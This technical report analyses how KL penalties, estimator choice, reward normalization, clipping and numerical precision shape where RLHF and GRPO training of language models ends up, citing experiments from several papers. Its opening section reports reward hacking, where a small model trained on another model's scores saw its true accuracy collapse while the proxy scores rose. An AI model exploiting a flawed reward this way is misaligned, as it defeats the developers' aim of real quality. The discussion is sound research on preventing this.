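The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In its experiments on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the paper applied early stopping to every run, with and without a KL penalty, based on win rate on the training prompts. If the penalty only had the effect of stopping a run early, it should not have raised win rates further. The table gives win rates against reference responses, in percent.

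| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Early stopping only | Early stopping and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |

The penalty helped at all three sizes. Part of the advantage may come from the search over penalty strengths, which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well. That probably does not explain a gain of 4 to 9 points at every size. More likely, the penalty led to better policies than early stopping alone could reach. Without reported scores at equal divergence, we cannot tell whether those policies were closer to the reference or better at the same distance.

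The same paper also shows the damage from stopping too late when the reward is easy to exploit. A model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on school mathematics, with another language model's scores as the reward. Without a KL penalty, its true accuracy peaked early and then fell while the scores rose. A model with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5 percent accuracy and ended at 1.9 percent without the penalty and 55.5 percent with it. Stopping at the right moment would have avoided much of the damage, but a developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality to find that moment, whereas the KL penalty doesn't require one during training.

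*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty is equivalent to a limit on the distance from the reference, and that a policy confined to a smaller region is still maximizing a flawed reward. The same criticism applies to early stopping, which also limits how far the policy follows the proxy reward without correcting the direction in which the proxy pushes it.

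### Two penalties across 500,000 training runs

The experiments on language models varied only a few settings at a time. *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent* (Kleuker, Plaat and Moerland, 2025) used small control problems, which made it possible to run more than 500,000 training seeds (repetitions with different random numbers). The paper distinguishes a regularizer that changes the objective, and so can move the optimum, from one that penalizes distance from the previous policy, and so affects the path training takes. In this report's notation, the first has weight β and the second 1/η. The main objective regularizer in the experiments was entropy, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

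*On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent* tested pairs of weights on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm, catching a falling object, and navigating a grid that requires long exploration. It usually tested 841 pairs, with five seeds per task for each pair and a million environment steps per run. The score was the return without any penalty.

On a grid with β along one axis and 1/η along the other, the good settings formed an L. Performance depended mainly on β where 1/η was small, and mainly on 1/η where β was small. Training failed when both penalties were close to zero. So over a limited run, the two could partly replace each other, although only β changes the optimum.

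One reason is that, with no entropy term, a run stopped after t updates from a uniform policy has an effective β of 1/(ηt). A heavy penalty on movement (a large 1/η) therefore keeps the final policy spread out, much as an entropy bonus would. This is probably only part of the explanation, because both penalties also average out errors in the estimated action values.

A second result fits the formula for the shift well. Kleuker and colleagues rescaled the rewards of the pole-balancing task so that the maximum return ranged from 5 to 1,000, and found that the smallest weight of each kind that still allowed learning grew roughly in proportion to the maximum return. In the formula, multiplying the rewards by ten leaves the shift after t updates unchanged if β and 1/η are also multiplied by ten.

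The substitution has limits. Reducing 1/η to zero during training hurt performance. With entropy and KL divergence as the two regularizers, the best 1 percent of settings averaged 0.94 to 0.99 of the maximum return when 1/η stayed constant and 0.48 to 0.97 when it was reduced to zero, with both ranges reflecting different ways of handling β. Reducing 1/η increases the step size, which in the exact theory would only speed up convergence. With noisy estimates, it also removes the averaging just when the policy should be settling, which may be why it hurt performance. Tomar and colleagues had found that reducing 1/η helped, but they trained without an entropy term.

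Kleuker and colleagues caution that their findings hold for small environments and a limited number of steps. The comparison with language models is also limited because a uniform reference contains no knowledge worth preserving, whereas a language model that drifts from its reference can lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Two settings on different arms of the L produced similar returns, but the study did not measure whether the resulting policies were similar.

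## How the KL term and the reward are coded: estimators, placement and normalization

In the theory so far, each update uses the exact KL penalty. Training code instead estimates the penalty from samples and computes gradients by automatic differentiation. Two programs with the same β, reward and reference can converge to different policies if they handle these steps differently.

### Three estimators

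Write w for π_ref(y)/π(y), the reference probability of a sampled response divided by its current probability. The common estimators, usually credited to a blog post by John Schulman, are

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½ (log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w

The average of k1 over responses from π is the KL divergence by definition. The average of k3 is also the KL divergence if π gives positive probability to everything the reference does, because w then averages to 1. The average of k2 only approximates the KL divergence, and the approximation is good when the two policies are close.

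In the two-response example at β = 0.5, the tilted policy has a divergence of 0.474. k1 is 1.18 for a sample of B and −0.82 for a sample of A, while k3 is 0.49 for B and 0.45 for A. Both average 0.474, but k3 became popular because it hardly varies between samples. k2 averages 0.568, so it overestimates the divergence here.

The advantage of k3 depends on the distributions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, drew 10,000 samples from a narrow bell curve to estimate its divergence from one five times as wide. The true value was 1.134. Across four repetitions, k1 averaged 1.13 every time, while k3's average ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 because rare samples with an enormous w contribute much of it.

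### What the software differentiates

An accurate estimate of the divergence can still have the wrong gradient. When the code adds β times an estimator to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), the software differentiates the estimator's formula with the sampled responses held fixed. The resulting gradient omits the effect of changing π on which responses get sampled.

The probabilities sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π(y) over responses from π is zero. Using this, the true gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of −log w · ∇log π(y). The estimators give the following:

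- For k1, the gradient is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero. The reference has dropped out, so β has no effect on the endpoint.
- For k2, the gradient is −log w · ∇log π(y), which is the correct one.
- For k3, the gradient is (1 − w) · ∇log π(y). The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the rest equals −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped.

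Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the restraint from k3 is accidental. The term w − 1 is there only to reduce noise, and multiplying it by any number λ would leave the estimate of the divergence unbiased. But the strength of the penalty would then be λβ, so setting λ = 0 would remove it.

Alternatively, the software can subtract β times the estimator from the reward without differentiating the estimator. The policy gradient then multiplies ∇log π(y) by the estimator's value.

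| Estimator | Weight on ∇log π as a loss | Weight on ∇log π in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1 (no penalty on average) | −log w (correct) |
| k2 | −log w (correct) | ½ (log w)² |
| k3 | 1 − w (reversed divergence) | w − 1 − log w |

k1 is therefore useless as a loss but correct in the reward, where the original RLHF recipes put it.

k3 in the reward is worse than useless. It is positive when a response has become more common than under the reference, but also when it has become rarer. In the second case the penalty makes the rare response rarer still. In the two-response example, the penalty on B exceeds the penalty on A by at most 0.186 while B is above its reference probability. For any β below about 5.4 that is too little to offset B's reward, so B's probability goes to 1. And if sampling noise at β = 1 happened to push B down to 0.05, the penalty on B would exceed that on A by 1.6,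 more than the reward of 1, and the correct response would disappear. k2 in the reward has the same defect.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient. For k3, the weights 1 − w and w − 1 − log w add up to −log w. Zhang and Ba get the same result in one term by multiplying k3 by π(y) divided by a frozen copy of itself. This factor equals 1, so it leaves the value unchanged, but its gradient supplies the missing part. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) logs the value of k3 and trains with the gradient of k2.

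This all assumes the samples come from the current policy. When the code makes several updates on one batch, the samples come from a slightly older policy, and k1 as a loss no longer averages to zero. Minimizing it lowers the probability of whatever the older policy produced, which pushes the current policy away from the older one, with no bound on how far. Liu and colleagues recommend weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one, a correction that code for KL losses usually omits. PPO applies this correction automatically when the penalty is in the reward.

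### The endpoint with k3 as a loss

With the reversed divergence, the best policy is no longer a tilted policy. Tang and Munos give its form:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is now whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two responses, with p for the probability of B, this reduces to p(1 − p) = β(p − 0.2).

| β | Intended probability of B | With k3 as a loss | Effective β with k3 |
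|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.447 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.653 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.932 | 0.812 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.922 | 0.26 |
| 0.04 | above 0.9999 | 0.968 | 0.21 |

The error would be easy to miss at β = 0.5, because the wrong response, A, has nearly the same probability there as under the intended penalty. At β = 0.1, A keeps a probability of 0.078 instead of 0.0002. For small β, its probability is about 0.8β, whereas under the intended penalty it shrinks exponentially in 1/β. Reducing the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.001 would lower the effective β only from 0.21 to 0.12.

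The effective β also varies between prompts. With a coefficient of 0.04, it is 0.21 on prompts where the reference policy succeeds 20 percent of the time and 0.13 on prompts where the reference succeeds 1 percent of the time. With pass/fail rewards, the endpoint for each prompt is still a tilted policy for some β, because responses with equal rewards have their reference probabilities multiplied by the same factor, but this generally doesn't hold for the endpoint with graded rewards.

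Tang and Munos confirmed that using k3 as a loss changes the endpoint in a problem with 100 responses and random rewards. Training with the correct gradient approached the tilted policy, and the remaining error shrank as they drew more samples per update. With the k3 loss, the distance from the tilted policy levelled off however many samples they used, while the distance from the reversed solution kept falling.

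k3 is less dependable in small batches than its formula implies. At the endpoint for β = 0.04, A makes up 3 percent of the samples but provides 97 percent of the pull back towards the reference, because w is about 25 for A and 0.2 for B. A group of eight responses would contain no A 77 percent of the time.

### One penalty per token or one per response

The divergence between two language models over whole responses is the expected sum of their divergences at each token. A loss that sums per-token estimates gets the value right but part of the gradient wrong, even with k2, because it ignores how the choice of one token changes the context for later tokens and therefore the divergence there.

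This can change the endpoint. Suppose the reference picks the opening token X or Y with equal probability. After X, the response ends with a reward of 0.5. After Y, the model faces the usual choice between A and B. At β = 0.5, the tilted policy picks Y 45.6 percent of the time, because making B more likely after Y adds divergence from the reference. The token-by-token loss leaves out that later divergence when it updates the opening token, so the policy picks Y 57.4 percent of the time.

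Zhang and Ba defend this departure from the objective. A whole-response penalty penalizes each token for the divergence of everything after it, and in a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens that penalty is large and noisy. They found that the whole-response penalty did not help in reasoning and tool-use tasks with reliable rewards, and they recommend the token-level loss there. Shah and colleagues instead recommend k1 in the reward, which covers the whole response. Their experiments aren't directly comparable with Zhang and Ba's. Zhang and Ba used a token-level loss with a corrected gradient, while Shah and colleagues compared k1 in the reward mainly with k3 as a token-level loss. Those two options differ in both the scope of the penalty and the direction of the divergence.

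### Experiments with language models

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the MATH problems at β = 0.001. Using k3 as a loss gave nearly the same curve of reward against divergence as using the correct gradient. They attribute this to the two divergences being almost equal while the policy is close to the reference. With such a small coefficient, training may also have stopped long before the penalty had much effect.

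The choice of gradient made a large difference in an experiment without the reward, which trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence between them. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while k3 as a loss made little progress. Gradients for the whole response reduced it faster still. The theory predicts the largest error when the policy is far from its reference, as it is at the start of this experiment.

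Liu and colleagues used a much stronger penalty, β = 0.5, with GRPO on about 7,300 math prompts. Each update used fresh samples, so the on-policy derivations apply. The table lists average benchmark scores in percent for two Qwen2.5-Math models.

| Training | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general reasoning | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
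| No KL penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 as a loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 as a loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 as a loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

k1 as a loss behaved almost like no penalty, though its β was the same as in the two runs that the penalty held back severely. The larger model even drifted further from the reference late in training than it did without the term, which Liu and colleagues put down to the added noise. A developer who monitored only the coefficient would have believed that a strong penalty was in force.

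k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weight 1 − w, which can never exceed 1, whereas −log w keeps growing as a response becomes more common. Missing rare samples would have the same effect, since most of k3's pull comes from them.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems with KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient, as expected from a penalty that makes rare responses rarer. Using k1 as a loss made some runs unstable, and the stable runs performed much like runs without a penalty. When they made four updates on each batch of samples, every Qwen run with k1 as a loss collapsed. A likely reason is that this loss pushes the policy away from the one that generated the samples.

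k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss were both stable, and k1 scored higher on every test. For Qwen2.5-7B after 250 steps, the accuracies in percent were:

| Test | k1 in reward, β = 0.05 | k1 in reward, β = 0.1 | k3 as loss, β = 0.05 | k3 as loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.0 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| College physics | 50.8 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 35.0 |
| College chemistry | 43.1 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 28.6 |
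| College biology | 64.7 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 42.5 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients produce better models, but their results could also reflect k3 being the stronger penalty at the same β. The two middle columns nearly match, so for this model k3 as a loss with β = 0.05 was about as restrictive as k1 in the reward with β = 0.1. Scores fell as β rose under both methods, so the weaker penalty would score higher at equal β. The measured divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) was lower with k3, which fits this explanation. But rescaling β does not explain every result. On MATH500, Llama scored 46.2 percent with k1 at β = 0.1 and 41.9 percent with k3 at β = 0.05. A fair test would tune β separately for each method, or compare the models at equal divergence.

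In a separate test with samples up to ten updates old, training was unstable without a KL penalty. A penalty with β = 0.005 stabilized it, both as k1 in the reward and as k3 in the loss.

The training libraries verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL have separate options for the KL term's estimator and its placement, so a published β identifies the objective only if the report also gives both settings.

### Dividing rewards by their standard deviation

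GRPO also normalizes each reward by subtracting the mean for the group of responses to the same prompt, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is harmless, but the division changes the ratio of reward to β by an amount that depends on the current policy.

With pass/fail rewards, a large group and success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward difference between right and wrong answers. If the KL term stays outside the division and has the correct gradient, the fixed point satisfies

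log-odds of B = reference log-odds + 1 / (β · √(p(1 − p)))

At β = 2, B ends at 0.409 instead of 0.292. As p approaches 1, the standard deviation goes to zero, so the normalized reward difference grows without limit, and faster than the KL penalty. For β below about 0.9, the penalty never matches the reward difference, so at β = 0.5, for example, there is no fixed point below 1.

Even at β = 2, there is a second, unstable solution at 0.994, and a policy that starts above it goes to 1. The starting policy can therefore affect where training ends, even with a fixed reference and a positive β. Vojnovic and Yun likewise give an example in which normalization with the correct KL divergence has more than one stationary policy.

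Mroueh adds a small constant ε to the variance, without which a fixed point is not guaranteed to exist. Developers add such constants for numerical safety, but they also help determine the endpoint. With ε = 0.00001 and β = 0.5, B's log-odds would end at about 631, leaving A with a probability above zero but negligible. Liu and colleagues suggest never dividing by less than about 0.1, mainly for learned reward models, where four rewards that differ by 0.00002 would otherwise turn into advantages of ±0.87. In the example, that floor would leave A with a probability of about 1 in 121 million.

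The size of the group also affects where training ends. With two responses per prompt, if one is right and the other wrong, their normalized advantages are +1 and −1. Otherwise both are zero. Averaged over the possible partners, B's advantage exceeds A's by 1, as if there were no normalization, so B ends at 0.649 for β = 0.5. In a group of G responses, a single wrong answer gets an advantage of −√(G − 1), which limits how far the reward difference can grow. With groups of 16, B ends at about 0.998.

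Normalization also cancels the reward scale, because doubling every reward doubles the standard deviation. The reward scale therefore no longer affects where training ends, apart from any effect of the added constant.

If the KL estimate is in the reward and the code normalizes the total, dividing by the standard deviation scales the reward and the penalty equally. At the tilted policy, r − β · k1 is the same for every response, so no response has an advantage and the intended endpoint is unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend including the penalty before normalizing. But when the code normalizes each prompt separately, a constant step size keeps overshooting near the endpoint, because dividing the tiny remaining differences by their standard deviation makes them large again.

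### GRPO with both changes

GRPO as published combines the normalization with k3 used as a loss. Vojnovic and Yun conclude that the stationary policies of this combination differ fundamentally from the tilted policy. For large groups and two responses, the stationarity condition is p − 0.2 = √(p(1 − p))/β.

| β | Tilted policy | Normalization, correct KL | Normalization, k3 as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
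| 2 | 0.292 | 0.409 | 0.449 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.681 | 0.670 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | goes to 1 | 0.871 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | goes to 1 | 0.994 |
| 0.04 | above 0.9999 | goes to 1 | 0.999 |

The reversed divergence gives GRPO an endpoint below 1 at every positive β. As A disappears, the pull from k3 grows in proportion to 1/(1 − p) and the normalized reward only in proportion to 1/√(1 − p), so the penalty eventually outweighs the reward. Correcting the gradient of the KL term but keeping the normalization would remove this limit. A developer who wants the tilted policy has to change both the gradient and the normalization, as Vojnovic and Yun also find.

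Mroueh's analysis assumes that each round is solved exactly, uses the correct KL term, and holds the normalization fixed within each round. Every fixed point then has a higher success rate than the reference, but the rounds do not always converge to one. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large weight. At a success rate of 0.001, a correct response has an advantage of about 32. With a reference at that rate and β = 5, the success rate jumps in one round, which shrinks the advantage, and then falls back in the next. Smaller updates would track the change in the standard deviation and could settle at the fixed point, near 0.009. How completely each round is solved is therefore a speed setting here that also determines whether training reaches the fixed point.

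To test the theory, Mroueh trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at β = 0.1 with groups of 16. After one pass through the data, the average success rate on test questions had risen from 21 to 37.5 percent. Success rates barely changed on questions the model had never solved, as predicted. The gap between measured success rates and the predicted fixed points narrowed and then levelled off, which Mroueh attributes to statistical and computational errors. But at β = 0.1, with either form of the KL term, the predicted success rate is close to 100 percent for almost any question the model can sometimes solve, far above the measured average. The run is good evidence for the direction of the change, but it probably stopped too early to show much about the endpoint.

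## Clipping, batch size and numerical precision: speed settings that can move the ceiling

Clipping, batch size and numerical precision do not appear in the formula for the tilted policy, and with exact gradients none of them would change where training ends. But in practice gradients are estimated from a limited number of samples, often generated by a slightly outdated sampler, so all three settings can affect the policy that training settles on.

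### Clipping with exact gradients

PPO measures how far the policy has moved from the sampler μ by the ratio ρ = π(y)/μ(y), usually computed token by token. It maximizes the average, over samples from μ, of

min( ρ · a, clip(ρ) · a )

where a is the advantage and clip(ρ) is the value nearest to ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A common choice of ε is 0.2. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, write out the gradient, which follows a simple rule. A sample with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a sample with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. All other samples contribute as if there were no clipping.

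Clipping doesn't change the fixed points when samples are fresh. Every ratio equals 1 when an update begins, so the first gradient is the same with and without clipping. If that gradient is zero, the policy doesn't move and every ratio stays within the clipping range; otherwise, the policy moves with or without clipping.

Clipping does slow training in the two-response example with β = 0.5 and η = 10. Without clipping, one update would raise the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.570. With ε = 0.2, samples of B stop contributing when B reaches 0.24, and samples of A stop when A has fallen from 0.8 to 0.64, so the update ends with B at 0.36. B needs four updates to reach 0.64 instead of two.

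### Sampling noise around the endpoint

Let ξ_t be the error at update t in the estimated advantage of B over A, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². With this error, the explicit update described earlier, a mirror-descent step on the reward minus the KL penalty, changes the log-odds of B as follows:

ℓ_{t+1} − ℓ* = (1 − ηβ) · (ℓ_t − ℓ*) + η · ξ_t

The errors keep pushing the policy away from the optimum, and the penalty keeps pulling it back. Once the two balance, an update leaves the variance V of the log-odds unchanged, so V = (1 − ηβ)² · V + η²σ². Solving for V gives

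V = ησ² / (β(2 − ηβ))

The table uses β = 0.5 and σ² = 1. The third column shows the probability of B one standard deviation below and above the optimum of 0.649.

| η | Standard deviation of the log-odds | Range for B | Standard deviation with a batch 16 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.626 to 0.671 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.573 to 0.718 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.368 to 0.854 | 0.29 |
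| 3 | 3.46 | 0.055 to 0.983 | 0.87 |

The log-odds are still right on average, but probability is a curved function of the log-odds, so the average probability is off. At η = 1, B's probability averages about 0.62 if the fluctuations follow a bell curve. A constant step size can therefore permanently lower the average reward.

σ² is inversely proportional to batch size. When ηβ is small, V is close to ησ²/(2β), so making the batch four times larger narrows the spread as much as making the step size four times smaller, but without slowing progress per update. If η decays to zero slowly enough that the step sizes sum to infinity, the spread vanishes, and step size and batch size again affect only speed. With the two-penalty update, the denominator of V is β(2 + ηβ), so V stays below σ²/β² however large the step size is.

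The noise can also disappear by itself. As the last section showed, when the KL penalty is in the reward, every response has zero advantage at the tilted policy. If each response always gets the same score, this holds for any batch and however old the sampler is. The remaining noise comes from inconsistent judges and from prompts that pull shared weights in different directions.

Without a KL penalty, nothing pulls the policy back towards the reference, so V grows without limit. The ratio between two equally good responses then drifts at random without showing up in the reward. After t updates, the variance of this drift is η²σ²t, where σ² is now the variance of the error in the estimated difference between the two responses.

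### How clipping turns noise into a shift

Clipping limits that are symmetric around a probability ratio of 1 let a response's log-probability fall further than it can rise. A ratio of 1.2 raises the log-probability by 0.182, while a ratio of 0.8 lowers it by 0.223. Suppose a rare response is at its tilted probability, and noise in the reward would raise or lower its log-probability by 0.3 with equal chance. If clipping stops each move exactly at its limit, the average move is −0.020 per update instead of zero.

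In GRPO, the KL penalty is outside the clipped term, so it keeps pulling the response back. With β = 0.5 and η = 0.1, it closes 5 percent of the gap per update. Push and pull balance when the log-odds are 0.41 too low, which leaves the response about a third less probable than intended. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses a higher upper limit, typically 1.28. The average push is then +0.012, and the response ends up about 27 percent too probable. In this simplified example, the clipping limits therefore affect where training ends.

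Clipping can also make training settle on the wrong response. Hsu and colleagues tested a problem with 100 actions, where the average reward was zero for about half of them, around 0.5 for about half, and 1 for a single best action. Clipped PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half of the runs. When a batch did not contain the best action, the update raised the probability of the mediocre ones, which made the best action even less likely to appear in the next batch. With a learning rate a hundred times smaller, 15 percent of runs still failed. When they replaced clipping with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy, all 20 runs succeeded.

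### Fitted ceilings from 400,000 GPU-hours

The largest measurement of such effects comes from Khatri and colleagues, who fitted this curve to their runs:

pass rate at compute C = R₀ + (R∞ − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, R∞ the asymptote, b an exponent that describes efficiency, and C_mid the compute at which the run has made half its total gain. (The paper's symbols for R∞ and b are A and B, but these letters already stand for the two responses here.) Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. Across three repetitions of the final recipe, the asymptote varied by at most ±0.015, so they adopted ±0.02 as the margin of error.

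Khatri and colleagues first changed one choice at a time in a basic algorithm. Each run used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or more where training stayed stable. Three ways of normalizing advantages performed alike. In the last section, dividing by the standard deviation moved the endpoint, but that effect depends on a KL penalty competing with the reward, and these runs had no penalty. Averaging the loss by prompt gave the highest asymptote of three aggregation methods, but they class both aggregation and normalization as choices that mainly affect efficiency.

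In these tests, computing the model's output layer with 32-bit numbers raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the DAPO loss with either GSPO or CISPO also raised it by a large margin. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. CISPO uses the ratio only as a capped weight, so every token keeps contributing to the gradient however far its ratio has moved.

The researchers tested batch size later, with an improved recipe. The table also includes a run that allowed longer responses.

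| Responses per batch | Maximum response length | Asymptote | Exponent b | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 14,000 tokens | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 768 | 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 | 14,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| 768 | 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |

The results for batch sizes of 512 and 768 differ by much less than the margin of error, so the evidence that batch size matters comes from the run with 2,048 responses. That run needed four times as much compute to make half of its gain, and a short comparison would have ranked it last. Lower noise is a plausible reason for its higher asymptote, since the learning rate was constant. But the formula for V assumes a KL penalty, so it can't be used to predict the size of the effect. Runs with smaller batches also stopped improving on other benchmarks while the pass rate on the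 held-out problems was still rising.

### Why most of the differences shrank

Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and reverted them one by one in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. All the asymptotes now fell within the margin of error, and the choices differed mainly in efficiency. For example, going back to the DAPO loss lowered the exponent from 2.01 to 1.77. The paper is inconsistent about how the handling of outdated samples affects training. The abstract lists this choice under efficiency, while an appendix describes it as one of the few that shift the asymptote. Reverting it in the full recipe did not measurably shift the asymptote, which supports the abstract's account.

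The differences are smaller partly because several choices guard against the same problem. The sampler and the training code run on different software and compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Higher precision reduces these disagreements, and CISPO is less sensitive to them than DAPO is, so removing one safeguard leaves the other in place. Khatri and colleagues report that under the full recipe, higher precision hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a much larger one. It brought large gains with GRPO- and DAPO-type losses.

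The first tests were also shorter and less stable. The basic algorithm broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 percent of responses were hitting the length limit. Anyone fitting a curve to a run that is about to fail can mistake the start of the failure for a ceiling.

These asymptotes are fitted values, not fixed points. Without a KL penalty, exact updates would bring the training pass rate to 1 on every problem that the model can solve at all. A fitted value of 0.61 on held-out problems reflects how well the model generalizes and how many problems it never solves. The value also depends on the type of curve fitted. An S-shaped curve fitted to the first half of the longest run (100,000 GPU-hours) predicted 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted 1.0.

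The sensitivity to clipping limits is harder to dismiss. When Khatri and colleagues raised DAPO's upper clipping limit, the asymptote rose to a maximum and then fell. They call this striking because most such settings change only the speed of convergence. With CISPO, caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave nearly the same results. This difference fits the argument about bias, because DAPO's limits discard gradients and so affect which tokens the model learns from, whereas a high CISPO cap only reduces the weight of a few. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) similarly reports that, for an image generator, the clipping range barely affected the speed of convergence but clearly affected final performance.

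These settings can matter even more in ordinary runs, which are much shorter. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) searched over the learning rate and its schedule, two kinds of clipping, the KL coefficient and the number of responses per prompt. The best settings raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the MATH problems to 48.6 percent, from 23.0 percent with a widely used default recipe. For a newer 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average over four tests rose only from 81.2 to 82.9 percent. The search changed all the settings at once, so the results don't show which one produced the gains. The KL coefficient is unlikely to have done so, since it never exceeded 0.005.

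### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Because the two programs disagree, ratios differ from 1 even before the policy has changed. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few parts of the network (the experts) for each token. In these models, a rounding error can switch a token to a different expert and sharply change its probability.

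The standard correction multiplies each token's gradient by k, the token's probability under the training program divided by its probability under the sampling program. This removes the shift in the average gradient for each token given the text before it, but a few tokens have an enormous k, which increases σ². Capping k reduces σ² but brings back part of the shift.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes a mask called IcePop that ignores every token whose k is below 1/2 or above 2. The developers combined it with ordinary clipping and removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement. For long tasks with tools, where the sampler may change several times during one response, they measure the ratio directly against the probabilities recorded during sampling. They then ignore any token outside the limits and discard responses that began too many model versions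 ago.

The same report shows how much numerical details can matter. Part of the model selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens at each position. When this selection could vary between identical runs, performance dropped drastically within a few training steps. A slightly slower method that always gives the same result solved the problem.

Yu and colleagues compared several corrections on three models trained on school mathematics. Their method, CIS, caps k more tightly for tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The table gives average percent accuracy over five tests, from three runs each.

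| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact k | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| k capped at a fixed value | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| More precise 16-bit format | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. IcePop's advantage over no correction is clear only for the first model, where it more than doubled the gain from training. The more precise number format made little difference for any of the three, whereas Khatri and colleagues saw a jump from 0.52 to 0.61. This is probably because mismatches in these models come mostly from different experts being selected, which better rounding reduces but does not prevent.

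The value of the cap can determine whether training works. On the first model, lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced average accuracy from 31.4 to 8.9 percent, far below the untrained model. The tighter cap affected only about 4 percent of tokens, but these were mainly tokens to which the model gave low probability. CIS affected a similar share of tokens without this drop in accuracy. So the bias depends on which tokens the cap affects as well as how many.

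### Trust regions on the sampler

A *trust region* is a limit on how far the policy may move from the sampler before new samples arrive. PPO's clipping approximates one using the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, but a single token's ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping limits, but moves only about 0.001 of the total probability. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19 of the total, but the ratio is 0.81, which is within the limits when clipping is set at 0.2.

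DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization) replaces the test on the ratio with a test on the divergence between policy and sampler. In its simplest form, it ignores a token if the policy's probability for it already differs from the sampler's by more than about 0.15 or 0.2 and the update would widen the gap. Like PPO, it keeps updates that bring the policy back towards the sampler. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) argues that a mask should always keep such updates, because they relax the constraint. The mask that the GLM-5 developers use for long tasks discards tokens outside its limits even when the update would bring the policy back.

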